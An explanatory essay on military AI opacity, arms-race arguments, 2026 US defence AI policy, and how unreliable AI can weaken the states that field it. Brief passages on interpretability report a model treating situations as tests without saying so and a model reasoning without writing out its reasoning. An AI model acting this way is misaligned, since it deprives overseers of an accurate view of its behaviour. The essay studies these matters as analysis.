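# Do opaque AI systems weaken the militaries that adopt them, and can an AI arms race be won?

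## What does it mean for a military AI system to be opaque?

An AI system is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot tell how it reaches its outputs or when it will fail. Armed forces use AI to find vehicles in radar images, rank possible targets, guide drones that have lost their radio link, and draft staff papers. Most of the newer systems use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many military systems are opaque, and governments are adopting them quickly. In January 2026, the head of the Pentagon ordered the US military to become an "AI-first" fighting force, as Singh (2026) recounts in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*.

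Critics of this course argue that a state can weaken itself by relying on AI it poorly understands, and that an AI arms race may have no winner.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argue that the United States may be giving China an advantage by lowering its safety thresholds to adopt AI faster. They argue that enemies can exploit flaws that safety engineers would have caught, and that poor performance leads to mistakes in the field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) examines the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly everything. It argues that the mere possibility that the first to build it could dominate everyone else risks an intense security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself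 make others less secure and lead them to respond. Humanity could also lose control of AI during such a race, in which case the leading government would lose too.

Either claim could be true without the other. If opaque systems harm their owners, a careless adopter would lose ground to a careful one, and the race would have a winner. Khlaaf and West worry about an outcome of this kind, in which America could end up behind China. Even if engineers came to understand their systems perfectly, two rivals armed with them could still frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. The claims are connected through the loss of control, since a developer who understood a system well would have a better chance of keeping control of it.

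### Learned numbers in place of written rules

A program that computes the path of an artillery shell consists of instructions that someone wrote. If it gives a wrong answer, an engineer can follow the calculation back to the faulty line.

A neural network, the usual product of modern machine learning, also runs on written code, but much the same code can sort tanks or holiday photographs. A large set of numbers, called weights, makes the network a tank classifier. An image enters as a list of pixel values. Each unit in the network multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a new value, layer after layer, until the last layer produces a score for every type of vehicle. During training, a program compares these scores with the correct label, works out how a small change in each weight would reduce the error, and makes the changes. The program repeats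 this many thousands of times with new images, and no one writes down what a tank looks like at any stage.

The owner of a neural network can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication, but no single weight or line of code explains why the network classified a particular image as a T-72 tank.

Opacity matters because a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten military vehicles. Networks now correctly identify the vehicle in about 99% of its test images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining frame of ground, which was 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the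 time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the ground in these images must contain information that identifies the vehicle. The details of how the images were collected, which might explain this, are not public.

This shows that a network could earn most of its score without the vehicle, but not that a network given the whole picture works that way. Other results suggest that it does. Shaya cites an experiment in which Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from a classifier's test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as far as when they masked the vehicle (27%). Some of that fall may have happened because the edited images looked unnatural. Shaya's second experiment avoids this problem by testing on new scenes instead. It used a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, with training images from sandstone and bare soil and test images from a factory, an urban area and woodland.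 Accuracy was 96.8% on the familiar scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. A network trained on the vehicles alone scored 30.8% on the new scenes, so learning from the background had made the first network less accurate there.

The headline score did not show how much a network relied on the background. Shaya also tested a network that had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR images, the same as the ordinary network, but with the vehicle removed it scored 79.2%, six points higher than the ordinary one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, that networks fit to the background in MSTAR. They noted that this is normally hidden because the test images share the background and the network is a black box.

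An operator also can't count on a warning when such a classifier is given images its training didn't prepare it for. In another of Shaya's tests, a network was trained on 30 vehicle types from two viewing angles and on ten more from only one, then tested on all 40 from the angle missing for the ten. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, it correctly identified 68.6% of images of the 30 types but only 9.0% of images of the other ten. It mislabeled nearly nine in ten images of those ten types as one of the 30. Someone who had tested the network only on the 30 types would have thought it fairly competent at that angle.

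All of this comes from public research collections. Whether a fielded classifier has the same fault depends on its training images, which outsiders can rarely examine.

Engineers can try to look inside an AI system through interpretability, the study of what goes on within trained networks. This research has concentrated on language models, the general-purpose systems such as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok that developers train on large amounts of text. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers first hoped to find single units that stood for single concepts, but there were none. From 2023 they had some success in matching combinations of units to concepts, the post says, but different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a combination that supposedly meant "God" also responded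 to text that was only awe-inspiring. Google DeepMind's team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar move by Anthropic's team towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey adds that one recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes the written reasoning a weaker guide to how it reaches its answers.

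Researchers have nonetheless made progress in reducing opacity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn another's internal values into sentences, and a further model to rebuild the values from the sentences alone. If the rebuilding works, the sentences must have carried much of the information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee a truthful explanation, and the researchers checked their findings by other means. Opacity is therefore a matter of degree and can be reduced. If an officer asked a developer why its language model had given certain advice, the developer might now be able to offer a useful lead, but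 someone would still need to check it.

### Trade secrets, classification and the double black box

Even if its engineers understood a network completely, it could still be opaque to the soldiers who use it and the officials who are accountable for it, because the supplier or the state may keep its workings secret.

Suppliers have commercial reasons for secrecy. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the legal scholar Ashley Deeks warns that technology companies may resist sharing data or algorithms with the government, misrepresent how reliable their systems are, and be careless or untruthful about their training data (quoted in Patel's 2025 review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*). The public may also learn little about a system. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) could establish little more about Palantir's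 Titan, a truck that processes sensor data for targeting, than that it uses AI and that the US Army has received two.

Classification is meant to keep information from enemies, but it also keeps it from legislators, judges, allies and most of the armed forces. Singh notes that the Pentagon's January strategy came with a classified annex. The public knows about Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people as possible targets, mainly through journalists who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts.

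The remedy depends on the barrier. A government can insist on a contract that gives its own engineers access to a supplier's data, and it can clear more people to read a secret file, but ordering someone to explain a network will not work if nobody understands it.

In *The Double Black Box*, an essay for Just Security that preceded the book, Deeks argues that national-security decision-making is already a black box, because officials work behind classification, courts largely defer to them, and Congress has thin staffing and limited expertise. Adding an AI system whose users, and often its programmers, cannot explain its recommendations puts a second black box inside the first. Outsiders then have a harder time checking the officials, and the officials cannot fully understand how their own decisions come about.

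*Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from the book, describes the practical effects. A government lawyer will struggle to trace the data a contractor used to train an algorithm, and so to judge whether anyone obtained it wrongfully. US freedom-of-information law does not cover contractors. Numerous officials freely admitted to staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Deeks points out that such officials face pressure to approve tools to win the AI race. Even without AI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how certain surveillance tools worked and misinformed the court that supervised them. Deeks expects neural networks to make such errors common.

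Most of Deeks's argument is about democratic accountability, meaning whether the government obeys the law, gives reasons and takes the blame. The part that bears on a country's strength is about competence. Secrecy reduces the number of people who examine a policy beforehand and helps officials conceal missteps afterwards, so a bad tool is likely to last longer inside the double black box than outside it. The argument does not settle whether any given tool is bad, and an excellent one could be inside the box too. Patel accepts Deeks's account of the problem but doubts some of the remedies, especially the idea that technology companies might restrain the agencies, given how hard those companies push for AI in national security.

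### Four kinds of military AI

The damage opacity can do depends on what the system is used for. Target-recognition software labels objects in images and other sensor data, as Shaya's classifiers do. Decision-support systems, such as Lavender, sort information or recommend actions, such as striking a particular target, and a person decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Language models search, summarise, draft and advise, and armed forces have begun to use them for staff work.

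Wood and colleagues argued in February 2026 that "military AI" is too broad a target for criticism, because an objection to one kind of system does not always apply to another. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make them doubt it, is a serious objection to software that recommends targets to a tired analyst. It has little bearing on a drone that finishes its last stretch alone after jamming has cut its radio link, where the worry is whether it hits the right thing. For weapons of that type, Wood and colleagues ask about training. The maker of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images, equivalent to roughly four to nine hours of film. (The comparison is loose, since developers presumably pick still images for their variety.) Language models, unlike radar classifiers,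 can invent facts or replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning. The problems also depend on how a language model is used. Wood and colleagues find few with GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that mostly retrieves passages from the department's own policies, and many with chatbots that compose text.

They are right to ask for precision, but different kinds of AI system can share the same flaws. Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform for intelligence analysis, applies image recognition to sensor feeds and lets analysts ask questions in plain English. If it misidentifies a vehicle, it could repeat the error to an analyst in a fluent sentence. Unrepresentative training examples can cause errors in any system that learns from examples. An autonomous system, however, need not be opaque. Autonomous weapons have existed for decades, and a missile that homes in on enemy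 radar transmissions can follow a rule that its designers wrote and could explain. A failure in one system is evidence about another if they share the feature that caused it.

### Capability, reliability and national security

What a system can do, what it will do, and whether it makes the country that owns it safer are separate questions. Capability is what a system can achieve under favourable conditions, and reliability is how consistently it does so in actual use. Engineers try to establish reliability through verification (does the system meet its specification?) and validation (does it serve its purpose in the setting where people will use it?). Shaya's network was capable of telling 40 vehicles apart with 96.8% accuracy, but it was not reliable, because it lost most of that accuracy when the scenery changed.

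National security is a matter of how exposed a country is to attack and coercion, not how good its equipment is. Unreliable weapons can sometimes improve it if they are cheap and their failures harm nobody on their own side, while capable and reliable weapons can make it worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state that cannot keep pace with a rival's arms may try to disrupt them. It has most reason to do so when the rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. According to the paper, superintelligence would threaten even a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a government that wants to stay independent could rationally respond with sabotage or attack. The leading country would then have a stronger force but face a greater danger of war. This conclusion assumes that superintelligence would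 confer such a lead. The argument holds only in a weaker form for most of the AI that armed forces use now, because an improvement such as a better radar classifier would alarm a rival much less.

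## Why do governments believe that the first military to master AI will win?

Vladimir Putin opened the Russian school year on 1 September 2017 with a "science lesson". He told students that AI was the future of all humankind and that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world", as Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, credits him with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. He also called a monopoly on AI "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how, according to AP's *Putin* (2017), but these remarks drew less attention.

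Putin's line was a prediction. A US commission supplied a fuller argument in 2021.

### The American commission and the Chinese doctrine

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and its 15 members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which all sell computing to the government. The commission's *Final Report* makes two separate claims about war. The first is that people cannot react fast enough to stop AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks, so facing such an enemy without AI would be "an invitation to disaster". The second is that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", meaning benefits that go to whoever adopts a technology before its rivals. The first claim is a reason to have AI by the time a war comes, but only the second is a reason to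 have it before everyone else.

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence thought that the US armed forces could lose their technical edge within a decade, and it wanted them ready for AI by 2025. In the chapter summary *AI and Warfare*, it urged senior officials to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies". But it also wanted what it called justified confidence in AI systems, and it saw reliability as part of the case for adopting them quickly. It warned that if the systems routinely failed, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not pay for them. It therefore asked for more capacity to test AI as well as more AI.

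China's leaders describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as a move from mechanization (machinery) through informatization (networks and data) to "intelligentization" (AI and other emerging technologies). According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), PLA doctrine holds that success in any kind of combat depends on having better information than the enemy. The PLA would therefore try to paralyse an opponent by striking its communication networks, sensors and command systems, and it wants AI to find the weak points and speed up the decision to attack them. Chai Shan, a Chinese military author whose work The Washington Times covered in February 2026, calls "intelligentized aerial combat" the inevitable future of air warfare. Others, such as Wang Ronghui, cited in the Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?*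 (2026), maintain that winning takes human initiative and creativity.

Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of those they studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests quick experiments, and they found no requests for major weapons. Many were for software to support decisions, which the PLA hopes will compensate for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. The requests show that the PLA is spending money on the doctrine, but they don't show whether suppliers delivered anything useful, and the set leaves out classified purchases.

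### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the AI strategy, addressed to the department's senior leaders and commanders, Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026).

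He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies would try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network would develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. GenAI.mil would give the department's three million staff access to commercial language models.

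Hegseth also told the department's digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for users to get the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models, arguing that the department could not work with models "that are months or years old".

A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute, including the Pentagon's own rules. Hegseth's list of possible barriers covers data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, contracting and hiring, as well as testing and certification. Officials were to weigh the trade-offs "as if we were at war".

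The most disputed sentence in the strategy is "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for the match between what a system does and what its makers or users intend. Pentagon officials also use it for agreement among offices. Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth repeated the claim right after complaining about slow committees. He may have meant either sense or both. The practical result is similar, because committees and certifiers are among the people who would catch a badly behaved system before it reached the troops.

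Hegseth also gave a reason for the ranking in *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*: "The fastest innovator and iterator will be the winner." He complained that the Pentagon does not accept failure, and so never learns. On this view, an early failure has some value because it shows engineers what to fix. SpaceX has learned a great deal from rockets that blew up, but those were test flights with nobody on board. Hegseth's plan for quarterly mock battles between units would also let the military learn from failures that do little harm. A failure in combat does far more harm, and the enemy may notice it first.

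### Presidential Memorandum 11

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national-security establishment on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration, which Trump blamed for "undue bureaucracy". The new memorandum's stated goal is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

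Trump divided the policy into four parts. Under "adoption", agencies must give their staff broad access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, "without delay". Under "adaptation", they must take commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers and fit it to its intended use. "Assurance" requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Agencies must test them, and no company may have the ability to switch off or secretly alter a system that troops depend on. "Accountability" keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and allowed 120 days for faster purchasing procedures and standard testing methods.

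The presidential text gives more room to safety than Hegseth's does. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that the presidential text keeps earlier language on human accountability but drops layers of review before deployment, and that it treats speed and safety as parallel processes instead of making one a condition for the other. The difference is considerable for a system that nobody fully understands, because soldiers may already be using it while evidence that it works is still being gathered.

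Trump's definitions also don't address opacity. Reliability means performing as required without failure, and robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended conditions. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct it. An agency could meet all four even if nobody could explain how the system reaches its outputs. That may be reasonable if good enough testing can replace understanding.

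### How would a lead in AI win wars?

Advocates of rapid adoption claim that AI lets a military decide faster than its enemy, field cheap weapons in large numbers, learn from combat data, and make gains that compound.

The argument about decisions often starts from the OODA loop, a model by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, then starts again. A Chinese military writer named Tang, quoted in The Strategist's *China military watch*, uses almost the same cycle and argues that whoever completes it fastest takes away the enemy's time to react. The American commissioners described how time is lost when a sensor finds a target and its data has to pass through a series of people before it reaches a weapon. AI could do some of the work in between. If a mobile missile launcher fires and drives away after 15 minutes, an army that needs 20 minutes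 to strike will always miss it, while one that needs ten can destroy it, so a fairly small gain in speed can decide whether a strike succeeds. But the enemy can undo the gain by moving after five minutes, and a quick strike is useful only if the target is the right one.

Removing the crew makes weapons cheaper. A drone can be small and disposable because, unlike an aircraft with a pilot, it doesn't have to be safe to fly or able to return. Drones with human operators still need a pilot for each aircraft and a radio link that the enemy can jam. AI on board could reduce the need for both, which would let a country fly many more drones. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up such forces, saying that the United States needed "both quality and quantity" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The Pentagon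 plans to establish the command by October 2027, but support in Congress looks uncertain (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*).

A military doesn't need to adopt AI first to field the larger force. For example, a country that adopts cheap drones second can still build more of them than the first adopter if it has the factories.

Combat data favours early users more directly. War supplies training examples that exercises can't fully imitate, such as real camouflage and jamming. Hegseth counts data from two decades of American operations as an advantage that no other military can copy, though he complained at SpaceX that much of it is in separate databases that engineers can't reach. The data may be less useful for a war with China, because much of it must come from campaigns against insurgents, who had no modern navy or air force.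 A system trained on it could face distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the conditions of its use.

The last mechanism is compounding, in which a head start grows into a larger lead. An army that fields a system early can use the data it gathers to improve the system, and the improved version then gathers better data. Two executives of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military, made a version of this argument in a report that The Washington Times (2026) described in January. They argued that America should use its first-mover advantage "before adversaries do". They acknowledged that the language models then in use mainly helped "clever junior staffers" to summarise emails and draft memos, and they expected the large gains to come from future networks of AI agents.

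When two armies improve at the same compound rate, the leader's relative advantage stays constant. If both improve by 10% a quarter and one starts a year earlier, it is 46% better by the time the other starts (1.1⁴ = 1.46), and it stays 46% better as long as both keep the same pace. The absolute gap widens, but the follower remains one year behind. The leader pulls away only if being ahead makes it improve faster, for example because its better AI speeds up the design of the next version. For the follower to catch up, copying must be easier than inventing. The belief that the first military to master AI will win therefore rests on an assumption about these rates, and evidence is needed to determine whether leads last in practice.

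### Ferguson on the war with Iran

Most of these arguments concern future wars, but Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and the director of the documentary *Inside Job*, applies them to the 2026 American war with Iran. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), he argues that the United States "lost a war it should have won" because it lacked large forces of AI-enabled drones and the means to stop Iran's.

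He takes Ukraine as his model. By his figures, Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, and hit 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026. Ukrainian companies work directly with front-line units and release new versions within weeks. The Pentagon's plan of December 2025 aimed for 300,000 drones by 2027, which he puts at about a twentieth of Ukrainian production. He thinks that with a similar effort the United States could have sent tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day over Iran's coast, launch sites and drone factories. Massed defensive drones could also have protected shipping and the Gulf's oil facilities, and might have kept the Strait of Hormuz open.

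Ferguson expects drone warfare to consolidate as the internet industry did, with huge forces controlled by AI models that run in large data centres, which only major powers could afford. He therefore rejects as "flatly wrong" other observers' conclusion from the war that cheap drones help small countries against large ones. He thinks the United States failed because it was a major power with an obsolete military.

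Nobody can rerun the war to check this. Ferguson's own account of the result also varies, and he later calls it a "stalemate/strategic victory" for Iran. His Ukrainian figures cover drones in general, so they are better evidence for the value of cheap drones in large numbers than for the value of AI. Much of what he says America lacked is factories, low prices and fast procurement, which waiving a test or installing the latest language model would not have supplied.

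Ukraine also casts some doubt on the idea that the leader in AI wins. It has no leading AI laboratory, yet Ferguson credits it with the most sophisticated drone forces in the world. He says that the ability to put technology to use, against the resistance of established interests, may matter more than anything else. That is a better argument for adopting and adapting technology quickly than for racing to build the best model. Ferguson argues for more military AI, but he also thinks that AI safety regulation is too weak. He discloses that he has stakes in six AI venture funds, Nvidia and many AI start-ups.

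### Weighing delay against failure

Hegseth's ranking can be written as an inequality. An army should field a system early if

expected loss from delay > expected loss from failure

where an expected loss is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its cost.

Suppose a base can install an AI-guided defence against drones now, or test it for six months first. There is a 10% chance of a drone attack during those months, which would kill 20 people without the system and none with it. Waiting would therefore lead to 0.10 × 20 = 2 expected deaths. The untested system has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly aircraft with ten people on board, and testing would certainly find the fault. Installing the system now would therefore lead to 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 expected deaths, so the base should install it. If the chance of a fault were above 20%, installing it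 now would lead to more than two expected deaths, and the base should wait.

Changing the assumptions can move that threshold a long way:

| Situation | Expected deaths from waiting | Chance of a fault above which the base should wait |
|---|---|---|
| The system would stop every attack, and testing would find the fault | 2 | 20% |
| The system would stop only half of attacks | 1 | 10% |
| Testing would find the fault only half the time | 2 | 40% |
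| An older version, without the fault, already stops 90% of attacks, and the new one would stop 95% | 0.1 | 1% |

Poor reliability weakens the case for fielding a system now in two ways. A system that often misses drones may also do harm, and the base gives up less protection by waiting for it. Weak testing strengthens the case for fielding now, because if six more months would find only half of the faults, waiting would avoid only half of the harm. An advocate of speed could fairly say that some of the Pentagon's reviews are weak in this way.

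The last row is relevant to the 30-day rule. Once an office has a working language model, it misses only the newer model's improvements while it waits. Those improvements might be large in cyber defence, where a new model may find weaknesses that the old one missed, and small in drafting memos. Every update can also introduce a new fault.

To apply the inequality to a real system, officials would need to know how likely an enemy is to exploit the delay, how much the system would improve on what the troops already have, how often it fails in the conditions where they will use it, how much harm a failure would do, and how many faults further testing would catch. Opacity makes the failure rate especially hard to estimate.

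Hegseth's memorandum does not estimate any of these quantities, though the classified annex might contain more. He asserts one ranking for everything from chatbots to strike planning, although the ranking could easily differ between a base under daily attack and software that selects targets. He ordered the department to measure how quickly it deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The last measure could pick up some failures, but he did not ask for a count of them.

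Parts of the Pentagon seem likely to struggle to measure how often their AI systems fail. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, an army can't learn how often a system fails, and it loses much of the learning that is supposed to justify fielding the system early.

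Advocates of speed have an answer to the demand for numbers. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced the 2021 report, Schmidt and his vice-chair Robert Work borrowed a dilemma from Henry Kissinger. Leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and by the time they know enough, that freedom has often gone. Schmidt and Work took this as a reason to make big decisions before all the facts were in. Gathering evidence takes time, which adds to the loss from delay. This is a good objection to waiting for certainty, but it doesn't show whether delay would do more harm than adopting a faulty system. Ignorance about an enemy's plans and ignorance about a system's faults both make the answer less certain.

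Officials can also field a system in a limited way, by installing it at a few bases or requiring a person to confirm each shot, and collect failure data while the possible harm is small. Hegseth moved in this direction with a memorandum on counter-drone systems, signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and officials are to give interim or conditional approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. This is closer to the inequality than the January ranking is, because the decision can differ from one system to the next.

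## How could an opaque system make the country that fields it less secure?

In his ranking, Hegseth treats safety as a source of delay. Khlaaf and West had already argued in 2025 that safety helps make a force effective, and that lowering safety thresholds to outpace China "may be precisely what disadvantages" the United States.

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone has to act. Khlaaf and West take the idea from Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later worked on civilian nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West point out that the United States adopted strict thresholds during its arms race with the Soviet Union, and they credit the thresholds with making US defences and infrastructure more dependable. In engineering, safety work also covers whether a system functions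 when its users need it. Vice President JD Vance has said that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future, and that building things such as reliable power plants will. Khlaaf and West reply that power plants are reliable because of this kind of safety work.

They don't compare how often American and Chinese systems fail. Lower thresholds would put the United States behind only if the failures hurt it more than the speed helped, and if China avoided the same mistake. China may not, since many of the PLA's own requests for AI set short deadlines. If both countries field poor systems, each is less secure than it could have been, but neither has necessarily fallen behind the other.

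The thesis also needs an explanation of how a faulty system could harm a whole country. Four mechanisms could cause damage on that scale: distribution shift, automation bias, common-cause failure (many units failing at once because they share a fault), and the loss of skills and backups.

### Distribution shift in war

An enemy at war has good reason to stop resembling the examples that a network learned from. Suppose a classifier on a drone finds 95% of vehicles parked in the open but only 30% of those under camouflage netting. If one vehicle in ten has netting, the drone finds 88.5% of them overall. Enemy crews then notice that vehicles under netting survive longer, and they cover nine in ten. The drone now finds 36.5%. Nobody has touched the software, and the enemy didn't need to know how it works. (An enemy who studied the network could go further and design something to fool it.)

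The drone's owner may be slow to notice that the classifier is missing vehicles. When it misses them, the screen shows an empty field, so a fall in detections looks much like an enemy withdrawal, and a commander could order an advance in response.

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also warn that engineers can cause this kind of failure while trying to improve a weapon. If they train its model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, each adjustment may fit the model more closely to Europe and make it worse in the tropics. Because such models are partly opaque, the engineers may not find out until the weapon is there.

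Some of what Shaya's radar network had learned carried over to unfamiliar scenery, where it scored about nine times as well as random guessing (22.8% against 2.5%). Khlaaf and West therefore go too far when they say that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution". But an army can't know beforehand how much of what a network has learned will carry over.

The usual remedy is to collect new examples and retrain, and the advocates of speed are right that it helps to do this quickly. An army that updates its software within weeks, as Ferguson says Ukrainian companies do, will recover from a new kind of camouflage sooner than one that takes a year, but it can't start until someone notices the failure.

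### Automation bias

Armies often have a person check an AI system's outputs for errors. Suppose a system is wrong once in 100 times. If the operator examines every output and catches 19 of every 20 errors, one output in 2,000 is an uncaught error. If the operator accepts everything, the rate is one in 100, which is 20 times as high, although a person approves every decision in both cases.

Operators can gradually stop checking a system's output for sensible reasons. When a system is right 99 times in 100, an operator who overrules it on a hunch will usually be wrong, and will learn to stop. The habit does little harm until conditions change. If the enemy's new camouflage makes the system wrong one time in three, the operator will still trust it as much as before. Opacity makes the change harder to spot, because an operator who sees only a label and a confidence score has little to check.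 Simmons-Edler and colleagues list such overtrust among the reasons failures can go undetected in the field.

Operators are sometimes right to accept an output, because some would do worse relying on their own judgement. But in those cases the human check adds very little, so the army should not count it as a safeguard.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each of which fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, as when motors wear out, the army loses about ten drones a day, and between three and 19 on more than 99% of days. It can plan for these losses by keeping spares.

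Now suppose that all 1,000 drones run the same model, which has a fault that appears on 1% of days, perhaps in a certain kind of haze. The average loss is still ten a day (0.01 × 1,000), but the army loses all its drones on one day in 100 and none on the rest. The chance of losing them all at least once in 100 days is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Running two models, each on half of the drones, would help if their faults were independent:

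| Arrangement | Average loss per day | Chance of losing at least 500 drones on some day in 100 | Chance of losing all 1,000 on some day in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| Two models, 500 drones each | 10 | 87% | 1% |
| One model | 10 | 63% | 63% |

The second model makes a large loss more likely but a total loss much rarer. An army that could still fight with half of its drones would therefore want two models, while an army that needed 600 of them would be better off with one model.

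A single drone's reliability would be 99% in every row, so that figure can't show the danger. A short trial might not show it either. With one shared model, there is a 74% chance that 30 days of testing would pass without a failure (0.99³⁰), and the testers might conclude that the drones were close to perfect.

Real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes. Drones in different places meet different weather and targets, so a shared fault need not disable all of them on the same day. Sharing a model also means that one correction repairs every drone. But if the fault depends on something the enemy does, such as hiding vehicles before an offensive, it will tend to appear when the army most needs its drones.

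Ordinary software can have a shared fault too, but engineers are more likely to work out what triggers it. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told agencies to get AI from many suppliers. This could reduce the danger if the suppliers' models don't have the same weaknesses, but models trained on similar data might well have them.

### The loss of skills and backups

A backup costs money every year and looks useless while the main system works, so an army that installs a good automatic system will be tempted to cut the posts, exercises and spare equipment it replaces. These cuts affect how much damage a failure does more than how likely it is. If the system breaks down in the first month after installation, the old crews can take over, but five years later there may be nobody left who knows how.

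A system can become more reliable while the army that owns it becomes more vulnerable. If engineers halve the chance of a failure, but the army has cut so many backups that a failure does three times as much damage, the expected loss rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

A country that fields an opaque system doesn't know when it will fail, so it must either pay for backups for everything the system does or risk going without. If it knew when the system would fail, it could save money by keeping backups only for those occasions.

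### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had run largely automatically and that the army had trained their operators to trust the software.

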